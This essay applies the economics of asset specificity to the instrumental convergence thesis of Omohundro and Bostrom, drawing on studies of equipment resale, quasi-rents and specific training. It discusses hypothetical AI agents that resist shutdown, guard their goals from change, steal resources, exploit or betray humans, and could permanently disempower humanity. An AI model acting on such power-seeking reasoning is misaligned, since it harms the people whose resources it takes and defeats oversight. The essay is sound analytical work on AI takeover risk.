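# Asset specificity and non-transferable resources as limits on instrumental convergence

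## Instrumental convergence and the assumption that resources serve any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of aims would share certain means, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. It matters in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems to allow predictions about a system whose aims nobody knows. Whatever the system's aims, the reasoning goes, more energy, material and computing power would help it achieve them, so it has a reason to acquire these resources, if necessary at people's expense.

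The argument for instrumental convergence works best for resources that are useful everywhere. Economists distinguish these general resources from specific assets, which are worth much more in their present use, place, hands or relationship than in the next best one. A tonne of steel is a general resource because it can become a girder, a server rack or a million paperclips, and it works as well for a thief as for the firm that bought it. A family doctor's standing with her patients is a specific asset. They tell her things they would tell nobody else and take medicines on her word because of how she has treated them for years. Somebody who seized her practice would get the building, equipment and files, but probably not her patients' trust.

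The case for convergence on resources is strong if AI agents' goals mostly require things like steel. But if many of those goals depend on things like a doctor's standing, an agent has less to gain from amassing resources in general, and it may lose by seizing what it needs.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five goals

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it seeks because it helps with a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with airline passengers. They buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they are especially fond of tickets. Likewise, an AI system with no built-in desire for resources will still gather them if its best plan includes doing so.

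The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off because that would stop it from playing. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro expected it to steal because he thought more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) would help with almost any goal.

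The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. He first defended what he called the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. If that is right, knowing that a system is very intelligent tells an observer little about what it is after. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis recovers some predictability. Certain instrumental values, he proposed, would raise the chance of an agent realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five:

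- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later. For software that can copy itself, the survival of any one copy may matter little.
- Goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions, although an agent with reliable expert advice may need less of its own.
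- Technological perfection. Better technology turns given inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. More inputs allow more of the same.

Bostrom hedged several of these, and his hedge on technology comes close to the economists' distinction. He observed that handloom weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, which threatened to make their skills obsolete. In economic terms, the weavers owned a specific asset, valuable at a handloom and worth much less anywhere else. In contrast, he argued that resources are useful for many different goals.

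### The step from basic resources to almost any goal

People gather wealth well beyond their biological needs, and Bostrom put much of this down to social motives such as status and influence. He nonetheless thought it entirely unwarranted, for two reasons, to expect a superintelligence with no social rivals to stop at modest resources, such as enough computing hardware to run its own mind.

The value of resources depends on their possible uses, which depend on the available technology. Bostrom claimed that an agent with mature technology could process time, space, matter and free energy "to serve almost any goal". It could run its own mind faster and for longer, create new lives or whole civilisations, and build backups and defences.

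His second reason is that an agent able to build a self-reproducing spacecraft (a von Neumann probe) can spread through much of the observable universe by building and launching just one. Acquiring more resources then takes so little effort that even a very small benefit justifies it. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check the count, then to check the check, and so on without end, provided it had nothing better to do. He argued that even an agent that cares only about one small region of space would find uses for matter from outside it.

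The claim that resources serve any goal depends heavily on the word "process". An agent can process steel by melting it down and recasting it. Taking apart a doctor's practice yields bricks, wiring and some chemical elements. Mature technology may make those elements more useful than they were before, but the process doesn't preserve the patients' opinion of their doctor.

A good reply on Bostrom's behalf is that his claim is about goals, and an agent can reach a goal without acquiring every asset that people now use to reach it. If the goal is healthy patients, an agent with enough steel, energy and computing power might build machines that heal so reliably that bedside manner no longer matters. Or it might work out how to earn the patients' trust from scratch. The doctor's standing would then be one route among several, and its specificity would be only a temporary obstacle. The reply is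 weaker if the goal is for these patients to go on confiding in this doctor. The argument therefore depends on how well general resources can replace specific ones, which will vary from goal to goal.

According to Arbital, a goal calls for all the energy an agent can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Making paperclips and making diamonds both pass this test. So does keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, since another star's worth of energy would guard the button slightly better. But even a slight improvement satisfies the test, so passing it shows only that the agent would always have some use for more energy. Energy could still be a small part of what the goal requires. A slight use for more energy becomes a reason for unlimited expansion only if resources become easier to acquire, as Bostrom argues they will.

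The same entry has a caveat that closely resembles asset specificity. A paperclip maximiser (the stock example of an AI agent that values nothing but paperclips) would not tear apart a working paperclip factory for its materials, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. The factory is worth more to the agent running than as scrap, but only because it already serves the agent's goal. A clinic is also worth more running than as scrap, but only to people who care about health, so the paperclip maximiser would have no such reason to spare it.

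In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a version of the convergence thesis mathematically. But he concedes that the assumption that generic resources such as money, energy and computing power help with any end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

Bostrom limited the claim. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may often find it not worthwhile to invest in acquiring more. He said the same may be true of agents whose rivals are about as powerful as they are. For instance, a latecomer may find that others have already secured every resource within reach. These exceptions are large, because no existing AI agent can turn arbitrary matter into whatever it needs, and today's agents run on chips, electricity and data centres supplied by firms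 and workers with their own skills and relationships. Bostrom's strongest claim applies to an agent at the far end of technological development, and much less to the less advanced agents that would have to come before it.

Computing power looks close to a universal need even without any such technology. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal about legal liability for AI agents, starts from the premise that an agent with any goal at all needs computing power to run, much as people need food. Whoever controls an agent's resources therefore has leverage over it, whatever its goal. This seems right, and it is a kind of convergence. But Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition requires more than that an agent needs some computing power to act. It requires something closer to the stronger condition that the agent can turn computing power into everything else its goal requires.

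### Thorstad's three claims

Arguments about AI risk often move from "resources would help" to "AI agents will take over" as if the distance were short. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides it into three claims:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would raise the chances of an agent achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
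- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad reads Bostrom's thesis as asserting Goal Realization and inferring Goal Pursuit from it. He doubts the inference because agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that scenarios of instrumental convergence tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have many values. Thorstad adds that even Goal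 Pursuit is too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe, since most people pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Most of Goal Realization still holds despite asset specificity. Steel is useful for a great many goals, no matter how much some of those goals also depend on trust. But specificity can reduce the number of things the claim covers and how much each of them helps.

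Asset specificity counts more strongly against Goal Pursuit, at least where pursuing something means taking it from whoever has it now. An agent that needs the doctor's standing has a reason to hire her, or to spend years earning a similar standing for itself, but little reason to seize her practice. Unlike Thorstad's own objection, this argument does not require the agent to have scruples. The bank robber's loot buys as much as honest money, so only conscience or the police will stop him. But even an agent with no conscience would gain nothing by stealing a reputation, because the theft would destroy it.

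Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the most vulnerable of the three. An agent whose goal depends on assets that exist only in people's skills, habits and dealings with one another would destroy those assets if it permanently disempowered those people. We don't know how many goals are like this, and there are two reasons for caution even if many are.

Thorstad's claim concerns a wide range of agents, but a catastrophe might need only one. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. If that agent is a paperclip maximiser that needs metal, other agents' need for doctors does not restrain it. Bostrom wrote that it might be possible to arrange matters so that an agent's best way of pursuing its goal is to promote human welfare, but that the agent would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to do better by destroying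 humanity. Restraint based on asset specificity has the same weakness, because an agent's need for a doctor holds it back only until it finds a substitute.

### Two literatures and two questions

A search in October 2026 found no paper that applies asset specificity to the instrumental convergence thesis. Economists and management scholars have begun to apply the concept to AI in other ways. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) uses it to examine where a firm's boundaries should lie when AI agents make it cheaper to buy work on the market. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has language-model agents play a customer and a supplier who must decide whether to adapt equipment to that customer alone. A renegotiable option contract had encouraged such investment in an experiment with people, but investment stayed at zero with the AI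 agents. Neither work examines what an AI agent with an unknown goal would try to acquire.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) comes closest in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that needs human-owned zinc to make paperclips, and asks when it would buy the zinc and when it would steal it. In his model, punishment aside, stealing an ample stock of zinc is always more profitable than buying it, because stolen zinc is as good as bought zinc and costs nothing. Only sanctions, people's ability to flee to a rival, or the prospect of zinc that has yet to be produced can hold the superintelligence back. A specific asset could reverse the ranking. If seizing the doctor's practice destroys her standing, paying her may be more profitable than robbing her, even where there are no police. Thompson does not make this argument. Like any other link between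 the economics of specific assets and the convergence thesis, it is an inference that needs its own defence.

How far the inference reaches depends on how much of what a goal requires is general, so that more steel, energy or computing power would supply it, and on what happens to the rest when an agent takes it from its present holder. A goal such as making paperclips requires few specific assets, so the effect of taking them hardly matters. Other goals may depend heavily on specific assets that keep much of their value when seized. A specialised chip factory is worth little as scrap, but it may run for a new owner if the staff stay, so an agent that needs one has a motive to take it whole. Specificity protects the present holders only where the agent's goal requires what they have, taking it would destroy much of its value, and the agent has no good substitute.

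## What makes an asset specific

An asset is specific to the extent that it would lose value if moved from its present use to the next best one. The loss can range from almost nothing to nearly all of the asset's value. A bread delivery van loses almost no value if it delivers parcels instead, but a machine that stamps one firm's name onto biscuits loses nearly all of its value if the firm closes.

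*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) calls durable investments specific when they are made to support a particular transaction and would be worth much less in other uses or to other users if that transaction ended early. Specificity has little to do with whether accountants class a cost as fixed or variable. An ordinary office building in a city centre is a fixed cost, yet another tenant could move in next month. The wages a firm pays its staff while they learn its procedures are a variable cost, but the firm can't recover them by selling what the staff have learned.

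Williamson traced the idea back at least to the economist Alfred Marshall. Marshall described a head clerk whose knowledge of people and affairs was useful only to the business that employed him. If the clerk left, the business might lose several times his salary and he would probably earn less than half of it elsewhere, while no rival would gain what the two had lost.

### A printing press and two publishers

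The quasi-rent of an asset is the part of its return that exceeds what it would earn in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained it with a printing press. The owner prints for a publisher who pays him $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase and installation, spread over the life of the press, come to another $4,000, so he just breaks even. If he moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Measured against that alternative, the quasi-rent is:

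$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day

There is also a second publisher, who would pay at most $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. The part of the quasi-rent that the first publisher can extract is the difference between the two publishers' payments:

$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

Once the press is in place, the first publisher could claim a bad year for newspapers and cut his payment to just above $3,500. The owner would do better to accept than to turn to the second publisher, although he would never have bought the press at that price. If there were no second publisher, he would have to accept anything above $2,500, because he would gain by moving the press only if the payment fell below that. The first publisher could then extract up to the whole $3,000.

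After running costs, the press earns $4,000 a day from the first publisher, $2,000 from the second and $1,000 elsewhere. The surviving share (τ) is the fraction of an asset's value that remains after it moves to another use or holder. For the press, τ is a half if the owner switches to the second publisher and a quarter if he moves the press elsewhere. If somebody seized the press and kept printing for the first publisher at the same site, τ could be close to 1. An asset can thus have several surviving shares, depending on how it moves, and resale prices reflect only the shares for moves that end in a sale.

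The owner also has power over the publisher. A newspaper that can't quickly find another press loses heavily from a single missed edition, so the owner could invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and demand more than $5,500. A court would find such claims hard to check. Klein and colleagues expected both sides to spend money protecting themselves, for instance by keeping standby equipment or buying less specialised machines. They also expected that, as assets became more specific, the parties would more often put both businesses under one owner instead of relying on contracts.

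Specificity therefore discourages removing an asset but encourages exploiting its owner. Anyone who takes the press away loses the quasi-rent, but a customer who forces down the owner's price captures part of it. An AI agent in the first publisher's position would have no reason to take the press, but it might well have reason to underpay the owner, or to buy him out so that he could never exploit it in the same way.

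Farm ownership patterns partly support this. In California in 1974, farmers owned all their land on 82 per cent of fruit and nut tree farms but on only 25 per cent of vegetable and melon farms, according to census figures that Klein and colleagues cite. Vegetables are harvested within the year, but a farmer who plants an orchard on rented land can't take the trees with him when he leaves. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) reported that there had been more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory by 2006 and that they broadly supported it.

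Asset specificity may not stop AI agents from seeking control, since agents with very different goals might each want to control the specific assets they depend on. That would be a narrower form of instrumental convergence than Bostrom's, because the agents would want control of different things.

### Who pays for training

Skills can be specific too. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general from specific training at work. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist trained by the army can work for steel or aircraft firms, and a doctor who has interned at one hospital can practise at another. Specific training makes a worker more productive mainly in the firm that provides it, as when a clerk learns where one company keeps its records and which of its customers pay late.

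Becker used the distinction to work out who pays. In a competitive labour market, other firms will offer a worker with general training a wage that reflects her new productivity. Her employer has to match it, so the employer gains nothing from having trained her and will provide the training only if somebody else bears the cost. She bears it herself by accepting a lower wage while she learns:

wage during training = what she could have produced without training − cost of the training

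Suppose a trainee could produce $100 worth of work a day, and her training costs $30 a day, including the work she doesn't do while she is learning. Becker's equation gives her a wage of $70 a day. She accepts it because her later wages will repay her.

Employers are willing to pay for specific training, unlike general training, because they can keep part of the return. Outside firms have no reason to bid for a worker's knowledge of another firm's filing system. In Becker's theory, the employer and the worker share both the cost and the return, so each has something to lose if the employment ends.

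The division is less clear in practice, since firms often pay for general training. One explanation, from *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002), is that the chance to give workers specific training also gives an employer a reason to invest in their general skills.

An asset can be general in more than one sense. The skill of Becker's machinist is general across firms because many firms could use it, but none can use it without employing him. A tonne of steel is general in a stronger sense because it keeps its value across both uses and owners. How far skills carry over from one task to another is a separate, empirical question.

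### Williamson's kinds

Williamson distinguished four kinds of specificity because they call for different contracts and forms of organisation. Site specificity applies to assets that are very expensive to move once in place. Physical asset specificity comes from an asset's design. Klein and colleagues give the example of early American steam locomotives, which builders made for particular speeds, gradients, loads, curves and even types of coal. Slight differences between engines made a large difference to running costs. Human asset specificity covers people like Marshall's clerk. Dedicated assets are ordinary equipment that a supplier buys only because one large customer has placed an order. Any one of the machines could serve other customers, but without the large order the supplier would have more machines than it needed.

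By the time of his Nobel lecture, Williamson had added brand names and timing to his list of types of asset specificity. Firms almost always own their brand names. Klein and colleagues argued that a firm that rented its name would hesitate to build up the name's reputation, because the owner could then raise the rent.

Timing can make the same kind of machine specific in one trade and general in another. Newspaper publishers have to print within hours, so they need a press nearby and generally own one. Book publishers plan months ahead, can use a press anywhere in the country and mostly don't own one. Magazine publishers fall in between. How specific a press is depends on what someone is trying to do with it and how soon, so it can't be determined by examining the press alone. An AI agent's goal and deadlines would likewise partly determine which of its assets were specific.

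People also have some choice about how specific to make an asset. Williamson noted that a buyer can redesign a product to need fewer specialised parts, with some loss of performance. Technology sometimes reduces that loss. Diesel locomotives were much more versatile than steam engines, and railways began to lease more of them. At least for locomotives, this gives some support to Bostrom's view that better technology makes resources more interchangeable. It is less clear that technology could make Marshall's clerk less specific in a similar way.

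### The fundamental transformation

Suppose a manufacturer invites bids for a component that 20 firms can make. The winner buys special tools for the job, and its workers learn to avoid the mistakes they made in the first few months. The two firms' engineers develop a shorthand and perhaps some trust. When the contract comes up for renewal, the other 19 firms can still bid, but any of them would have to buy the tools and go through the same learning. The manufacturer now has, in effect, one supplier, and the supplier has tools worth little to anyone but this manufacturer.

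Williamson called this change from many bidders to a single pair the "fundamental transformation". It depends on the specific investment, and a long relationship alone doesn't produce it. A supplier of standard bolts may keep a contract for 20 years, but only by matching its rivals' prices at each renewal. The transformation can also happen without anyone planning it. Special tools tie the parties together as soon as the supplier buys them, while ties from learning on the job build up gradually.

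Williamson thought asset specificity caused trouble only because people can't foresee everything and some will exploit the gaps in a contract. If the manufacturer and the supplier could write a complete contract, or rely entirely on each other's promises, neither would have to fear being stuck with the other. But the tools would still be worth little to anyone else. Even perfectly honest or far-sighted AI agents would face that loss of value, though they might avoid the haggling.

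General resources often become specific assets in this way. The supplier's tools began as steel, electricity and engineers' time, which all had many other uses. Two agents with unrelated goals might compete for the same tonne of steel, and Bostrom's argument covers this case well. Once one of them has made the steel into tools for its own purposes, the other would get only scrap by taking them. Convergence is therefore strongest over resources that nobody has yet committed to a purpose, and it weakens as agents commit them.

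An agent could keep its resources uncommitted, but they would then do little for its goal beyond keeping its options open. It could also reverse some commitments, for example by melting down steel for reuse, which might take few resources with the mature technology Bostrom has in mind. But it could not recover the electricity and engineers' time it had already used.

### What ties an asset down

Williamson designed his categories of asset specificity to explain contracts between firms. Asking what an asset's value depends on is more useful for working out what an agent would gain by taking it. The value can depend on at least five things.

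| Tie | Example | What reduces the value | What need not reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | A mould for one shape of bottle | Switching to another product | A new owner who makes the same bottle |
| A place | A mine | Removal | A new owner who works it where it is |
| A holder | A security clearance | A change of holder | The holder's move to another city |
| A relationship | A friendship | Replacing either friend | A change in how the friends spend their time |
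| Being the only one of its kind | An original manuscript | Replacing it with a copy | A new owner or a new place |

A thief who takes a mould, a mine or a manuscript loses little of its value if he wants it for its existing use. But when an asset's value depends on who holds it or on a particular relationship, someone who simply replaces the holder cannot obtain that value.

A mine is partly a general resource. A company can ship the ore anywhere, but it can't move the shafts and tunnels, so it is in a weak position if the local government raises its taxes. Klein and colleagues called the relevance of their argument to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious".

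A bottle mould ties its owner to a product and, if only one drinks company sells that shape of bottle, to that company too. Someone who seized the mould could keep making the bottles but would still need the company to buy them. How much someone loses by seizing an asset depends on which of its ties they break.

An asset's tie to its holder depends partly on other people's ability to tell holders apart. A government, for example, grants a security clearance to a named person after investigating her past. Someone who stole her pass might get through the door by impersonating her until a guard looked closely. He would get some of the benefits of the clearance, but it would still be based on her past, not his.

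Friendship seems the hardest of these things to take. An outsider cannot acquire other people's friendships, but Klein and colleagues pointed out that he may still be able to extract their quasi-rent. They compared golf courses, which private owners often run for a daily fee, with country clubs, which the members usually own jointly. Club members also dine, dance and play cards together. If an outsider owned a club, he could wait until the members had become friends and then raise the fees, knowing that they would find it hard to leave together. He could also threaten to spoil the friendships by admitting people the members disliked.

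The original manuscript fits least well. A library that bought it from another library could display it just as well and might value it just as highly, so there may be no quasi-rent at all. The manuscript is special because somebody who wants the original will accept no substitute. Here a person's goal is tied to the asset, whereas the mould is tied to a use. Both limit how far general resources can help, but in different ways. More steel will not produce another original, and an agent that wants the original has a strong reason to seek it.

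### Scarcity, illiquidity and legal inalienability

It is easy to confuse specificity with three other properties, because many assets have several of them at once. Each can occur alone.

Gold is scarce but not specific, because a new owner can use it as well as the old one and dealers will buy it the same day. Klein and colleagues made the same distinction between a quasi-rent and a monopoly rent, which is the extra return an asset earns because others can't enter the market with similar ones. An asset that moves freely between users may earn a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent, while a press bolted to the floor may earn a quasi-rent even though anyone is free to install another. Scarcity gives agents a stronger motive to compete for a resource, so it tends to support the convergence thesis.

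A small company's bond that hardly anybody trades is illiquid, meaning that its owner can't quickly sell it for what it is worth. But it pays the same interest to whoever holds it, and there are plenty of similar bonds. With enough time, the owner could find a buyer at a fair price. Waiting doesn't recover the value of a specific asset in the same way, because the next user has less use for it. Illiquidity also matters much less to somebody who takes an asset to use it than to somebody who takes it to sell it.

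An asset is legally inalienable if the law forbids its owner to transfer it. For example, some governments give food vouchers to everyone below a certain income and forbid them to sell the vouchers. Other people could use the vouchers to buy the same groceries, and many would pay for them, so only enforcement of the ban prevents their sale.

A mould for a bottle shape that only one company uses can be specific without being scarce, non-transferable or slow to sell. Any toolmaker could cut another from the drawings. The owner is free to sell the mould and could get the scrap price the same day, and a year of searching for an outside buyer would not raise the offer by much. An agent that wanted to make something else would gain only the steel by taking it, whether or not the law protected it from theft.

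## How much value equipment keeps when it is moved

A mould worth only its scrap price is an extreme case. Most equipment has some second use, and economists have estimated its value there from auction records and valuers' reports on bankrupt companies. The estimates in the two main studies are 28 and 35 per cent of cost, after allowing for age. These figures give a first idea of how much value an AI agent might lose by moving equipment to another use. But they are based on prices, and an agent that took a machine for its own use wouldn't have to sell it.

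### Three closed aerospace plants

US defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995, and many plants closed. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) follows the equipment from three large plants in southern California, which sold more than 20,000 lots for $18.7 million. The plants were short of orders, but nothing was wrong with their machines. They sold all their equipment, not just the machines they could most easily spare.

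For 127 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant, Ramey and Shapiro knew what the company had originally paid. They adjusted each price for inflation and then subtracted an allowance for age, which they estimated from the sales themselves and which averaged about 5 per cent a year. Leaving aside a small constant and an adjustment for rebuilt machines, their model was:

sale price = (1 − discount) × replacement cost

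The discount is the loss that age doesn't explain. Altogether, the lots fetched 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost.

More specialised equipment lost more of its value. The discount was 42 per cent for forklifts and 63 per cent for machine tools such as lathes and milling machines. It was 84 per cent for gantry profilers, which are 75 feet or more in length and cut large pieces of wing and fuselage. On these estimates, a company that bought a machine tool for $100,000 and resold it immediately would get about $38,000, or about $17,000 for a profiler bought at the same price. The sample included only six lots of forklifts and seven of profilers, so the exact figures for those two are less reliable than the ranking.

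A company outside the aerospace industry bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles per hour and rented it to customers such as architects and designers of bicycle helmets. The tunnel worked as well as before, but most of these customers needed only low speeds, so its high speeds were worth nothing to them.

Other aerospace firms paid about 40 per cent more than buyers outside the industry for comparable equipment, and roughly twice as much for the newest machine tools. They bought 24 per cent, by value, of the equipment from the three plants, although aerospace accounted for less than 1 per cent of US spending on new equipment.

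The gap between what aerospace firms and outsiders paid is a better guide to the surviving share than the 28 cents, which is measured against the cost of a new machine. Aerospace had so few orders that its equipment was worth much less than that even within the industry. If an aerospace firm would pay $140 for a machine and an outsider would pay $100, about 70 per cent of its value survives the move out of aerospace. For the newest machine tools, about half survives. Both shares would probably be lower in normal times, when aerospace firms would bid more, so Ramey and Shapiro treat their premiums as a lower bound.

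Used aircraft lost far less value. In 391 sales by airlines between 1978 and 1991, when the industry was growing, the discount was about 3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An aircraft can be flown to its buyer, who can use it for the same purpose as the seller did. Aerospace workers' pay also fell by much less than the value of the machines. Those who left their employer and stayed in work in California earned 4 to 5 per cent less on average than before.

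### Estimates from bankruptcies

Equipment in other industries may be harder to resell. An auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rated 10 out of 10 for how easily it could be sold to other sectors, while steel equipment rated 2. Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* covers nearly 50 industries using bankruptcy reports. A US company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code keeps operating, but it must report what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. Specialist valuers who inspect the assets usually make these estimates. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these reports, filed between 2000 and 2018, and divided each estimate by the asset's book value (its cost less depreciation).

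In the average industry, plant and equipment would recover 35 per cent of book value. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for car dealers to 62 per cent for transportation services. It also varied widely between assets of the same business. Clothing shops often rent their premises, so much of the property they own consists of fittings for a particular shop. Their property and equipment would recover 8 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for their stock of clothes.

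These are estimates rather than sale prices, and a company that wants to avoid being broken up has some reason to make them low. But where both estimates and auction results exist, they are close. The filings imply a rate of 32 per cent for aerospace equipment, compared with 28 per cent in the California sales.

Kermani and Ma then asked which physical properties of the equipment explained the differences between industries. They measured mobility by the cost of transporting equipment relative to the cost of making it, and durability by how fast it depreciates. For customisation they used the share of production costs that goes on design and related services, on the reasoning that custom-made equipment needs more design. Their model predicts how far the average recovery rate would rise if each obstacle disappeared:

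| Obstacle removed | Predicted rise in recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Transport costs | 12 percentage points |
| Customisation | 58 percentage points |
| Depreciation | 11 percentage points |

Together these would bring the rate to slightly over 100 per cent. That is a bold extrapolation, because no real industry uses equipment that needs no design and never wears out. The three properties, along with the share of equipment in an industry's fixed assets, explain only 38 per cent of the variation between industries. But customisation matters far more than the other two properties in these estimates, so most of the loss seems to come from equipment being built for a particular use.

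Booms and slumps matter less. When an industry's sales growth was 10 percentage points higher, the recovery rate was only about 1.5 points higher.

Low resale values make companies cautious about investing. Kermani and Ma found that listed companies cut investment in plant and equipment when their prospects became more uncertain, mainly in industries with low recovery rates. At a recovery rate of 100 per cent, the estimated effect was roughly zero. An AI agent that didn't know what it would need later would have a similar reason to delay turning steel and electricity into specialised machinery. In this case, specificity strengthens the case for instrumental convergence, because it gives uncertain agents a reason to prefer general resources.

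### The dispute over intangible assets

Companies also own intangible assets, such as patents, licences and customer data. Earlier research had generally assumed that these lose nearly all their value in a liquidation. Kermani and Ma found that liquidations recovered 25 per cent of intangibles' book value in the average industry. The figure was 32 per cent without goodwill, the amount a company paid for another firm beyond the book value of that firm's assets. Intangibles grew from 6 to 26 per cent of listed companies' book assets between 1990 and 2016, but Kermani and Ma concluded that this had not significantly reduced what the companies would fetch in a liquidation.

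Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that the high recovery rates come from an accounting mismatch. Companies generally record an intangible asset on the balance sheet if they bought it, but not if they developed it. The liquidation estimates can include money from both kinds, while the book values leave out most of what companies spent on developing their own. For AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, this produced a recovery rate of 421 per cent on routes, airport slots and gates. Companies that had bought no intangibles had no book value to divide by, so the average excluded them, including Mesa Airlines, which listed no recoveries from intangibles.

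Payne-Mann and Sloan added an estimate of each company's spending on its own intangibles. They counted all its research and development spending and 30 per cent of its selling and administrative spending, minus an allowance for age. AMR's rate fell to 89 per cent. The average across industries fell to 2.85 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate for plant and equipment.

Correcting the mismatch should lower the average, but the size of the correction is less certain because nobody knows what share of administrative spending creates a lasting asset. In 161 of the 327 cases, the company's report listed neither a book value nor a recovery for intangibles, and Payne-Mann and Sloan entered a recovery of zero. They accept that valuers may sometimes have left out small amounts. Other errors make even the corrected rates too high. For example, companies often write down their assets before bankruptcy,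 which makes any recovery a larger share of book value. This affects plant and equipment too, so the 35 per cent may also be somewhat high.

Intangible assets also differ in how much value they keep. In one of Payne-Mann and Sloan's regressions, which left out airlines, utilities and communications companies, each extra dollar of intangibles on the books other than goodwill added about 13 cents to the recovery. Licences and patents that a company can sell separately may therefore keep appreciably more of their value than the average intangible asset, though still much less than machines.

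An asset can recover little of its cost without being specific. A failed advertising campaign recovers nothing, but it was also worth nothing to the company that paid for it, and bankrupt companies have probably had more failures than most. The corrected rates are good evidence that intangibles seldom fetch much when sold separately, but weaker evidence about how much value a successful company's intangibles would keep if moved.

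### Resale value and physical convertibility

The resale price of equipment depends on who is looking for it, what they can do with it and how long the seller can wait. One of the three aerospace plants belonged to a heavily indebted company, which sold everything at public auctions. Less than 5 per cent of its equipment by value went to other aerospace firms. Another plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months selling privately before holding an auction, and 32 per cent of its equipment went to aerospace firms. The two plants seemed to have similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attributed the difference to the indebted owner's impatience. An AI agent better at finding buyers might get more for the same machines.

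What matters to an agent that wants a machine for its own purposes is the machine's physical convertibility, meaning how much value the agent could get from the machine by using it unchanged, reworking it or scrapping it, after paying the costs. Assuming the agent picks the best of these options, the surviving share is:

τ = value to the agent under its best option, net of costs ÷ value in present use

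Suppose a profiler is worth $100,000 in an aircraft factory and $17,000 to the best outside buyer. If an agent could spend $20,000 turning it into a machine worth $60,000 for some other job, the agent would keep $40,000 of value, so τ would be 0.4. If the agent could only melt the profiler down for $5,000 worth of metal, τ would be 0.05. Estimating τ from the resale price would give 0.17, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

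Ramey and Shapiro write that a wind tunnel would be worth much more outside aerospace than the real one was if somebody could break it down and remake it as other equipment at no cost. Bostrom assumes something close to this about mature technology. If customisation accounts for most of the loss in value, as Kermani and Ma's estimates suggest, an agent that could cheaply redesign equipment would avoid much of that loss, so today's recovery rates are a poor guide to what it would lose.

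An agent that seized used machine tools could get less value from them than ordinary buyers do. The firms that bid for such tools usually have machinists, somewhere to install the tools, and customers for the parts they make. An agent with none of these might get only the value of the metal. It would also get less if it had to sell quickly, since the valuers in the bankruptcy cases assumed that sellers had at least six months.

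An agent that could easily turn a profiler into any machine it liked could probably build that machine from raw steel with little extra effort. It would then have little reason to want the profiler rather than a similar weight of any other metal. Technology that makes specialised equipment easier to convert therefore also makes it easier to do without, and shifts the agent's demand towards steel and energy, as Bostrom's argument implies.

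Equipment can be worth taking even if it loses most of its value when moved. Thieves strip copper pipes from empty houses and sell them for far less than they cost to replace, but still profit because they didn't pay for them. Similarly, an agent that kept only 17 cents of each dollar's worth of equipment would gain 17 cents if taking the equipment cost it nothing. It would leave the equipment in place only if it gained more by doing so.

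That may often be possible if the agent wants what a company produces. Kermani and Ma compared what companies were worth as operating businesses with what their assets would fetch separately. The separate assets were worth about half as much as the business for the median company in Chapter 11, and about a third as much for the median listed company. An agent that wanted a company's products would usually lose a lot by breaking it up, so it would have a reason to take the company whole, as it would a chip factory.

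## Where the formal arguments assume that resources can be moved

Copper thieves profit from stealing pipes even though the pipes lose most of their value when removed from a house. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that an agent with almost any goal would gain by taking resources or seeking power. The implications of their proofs for specific assets depend on what the agent can do with a resource once it has it.

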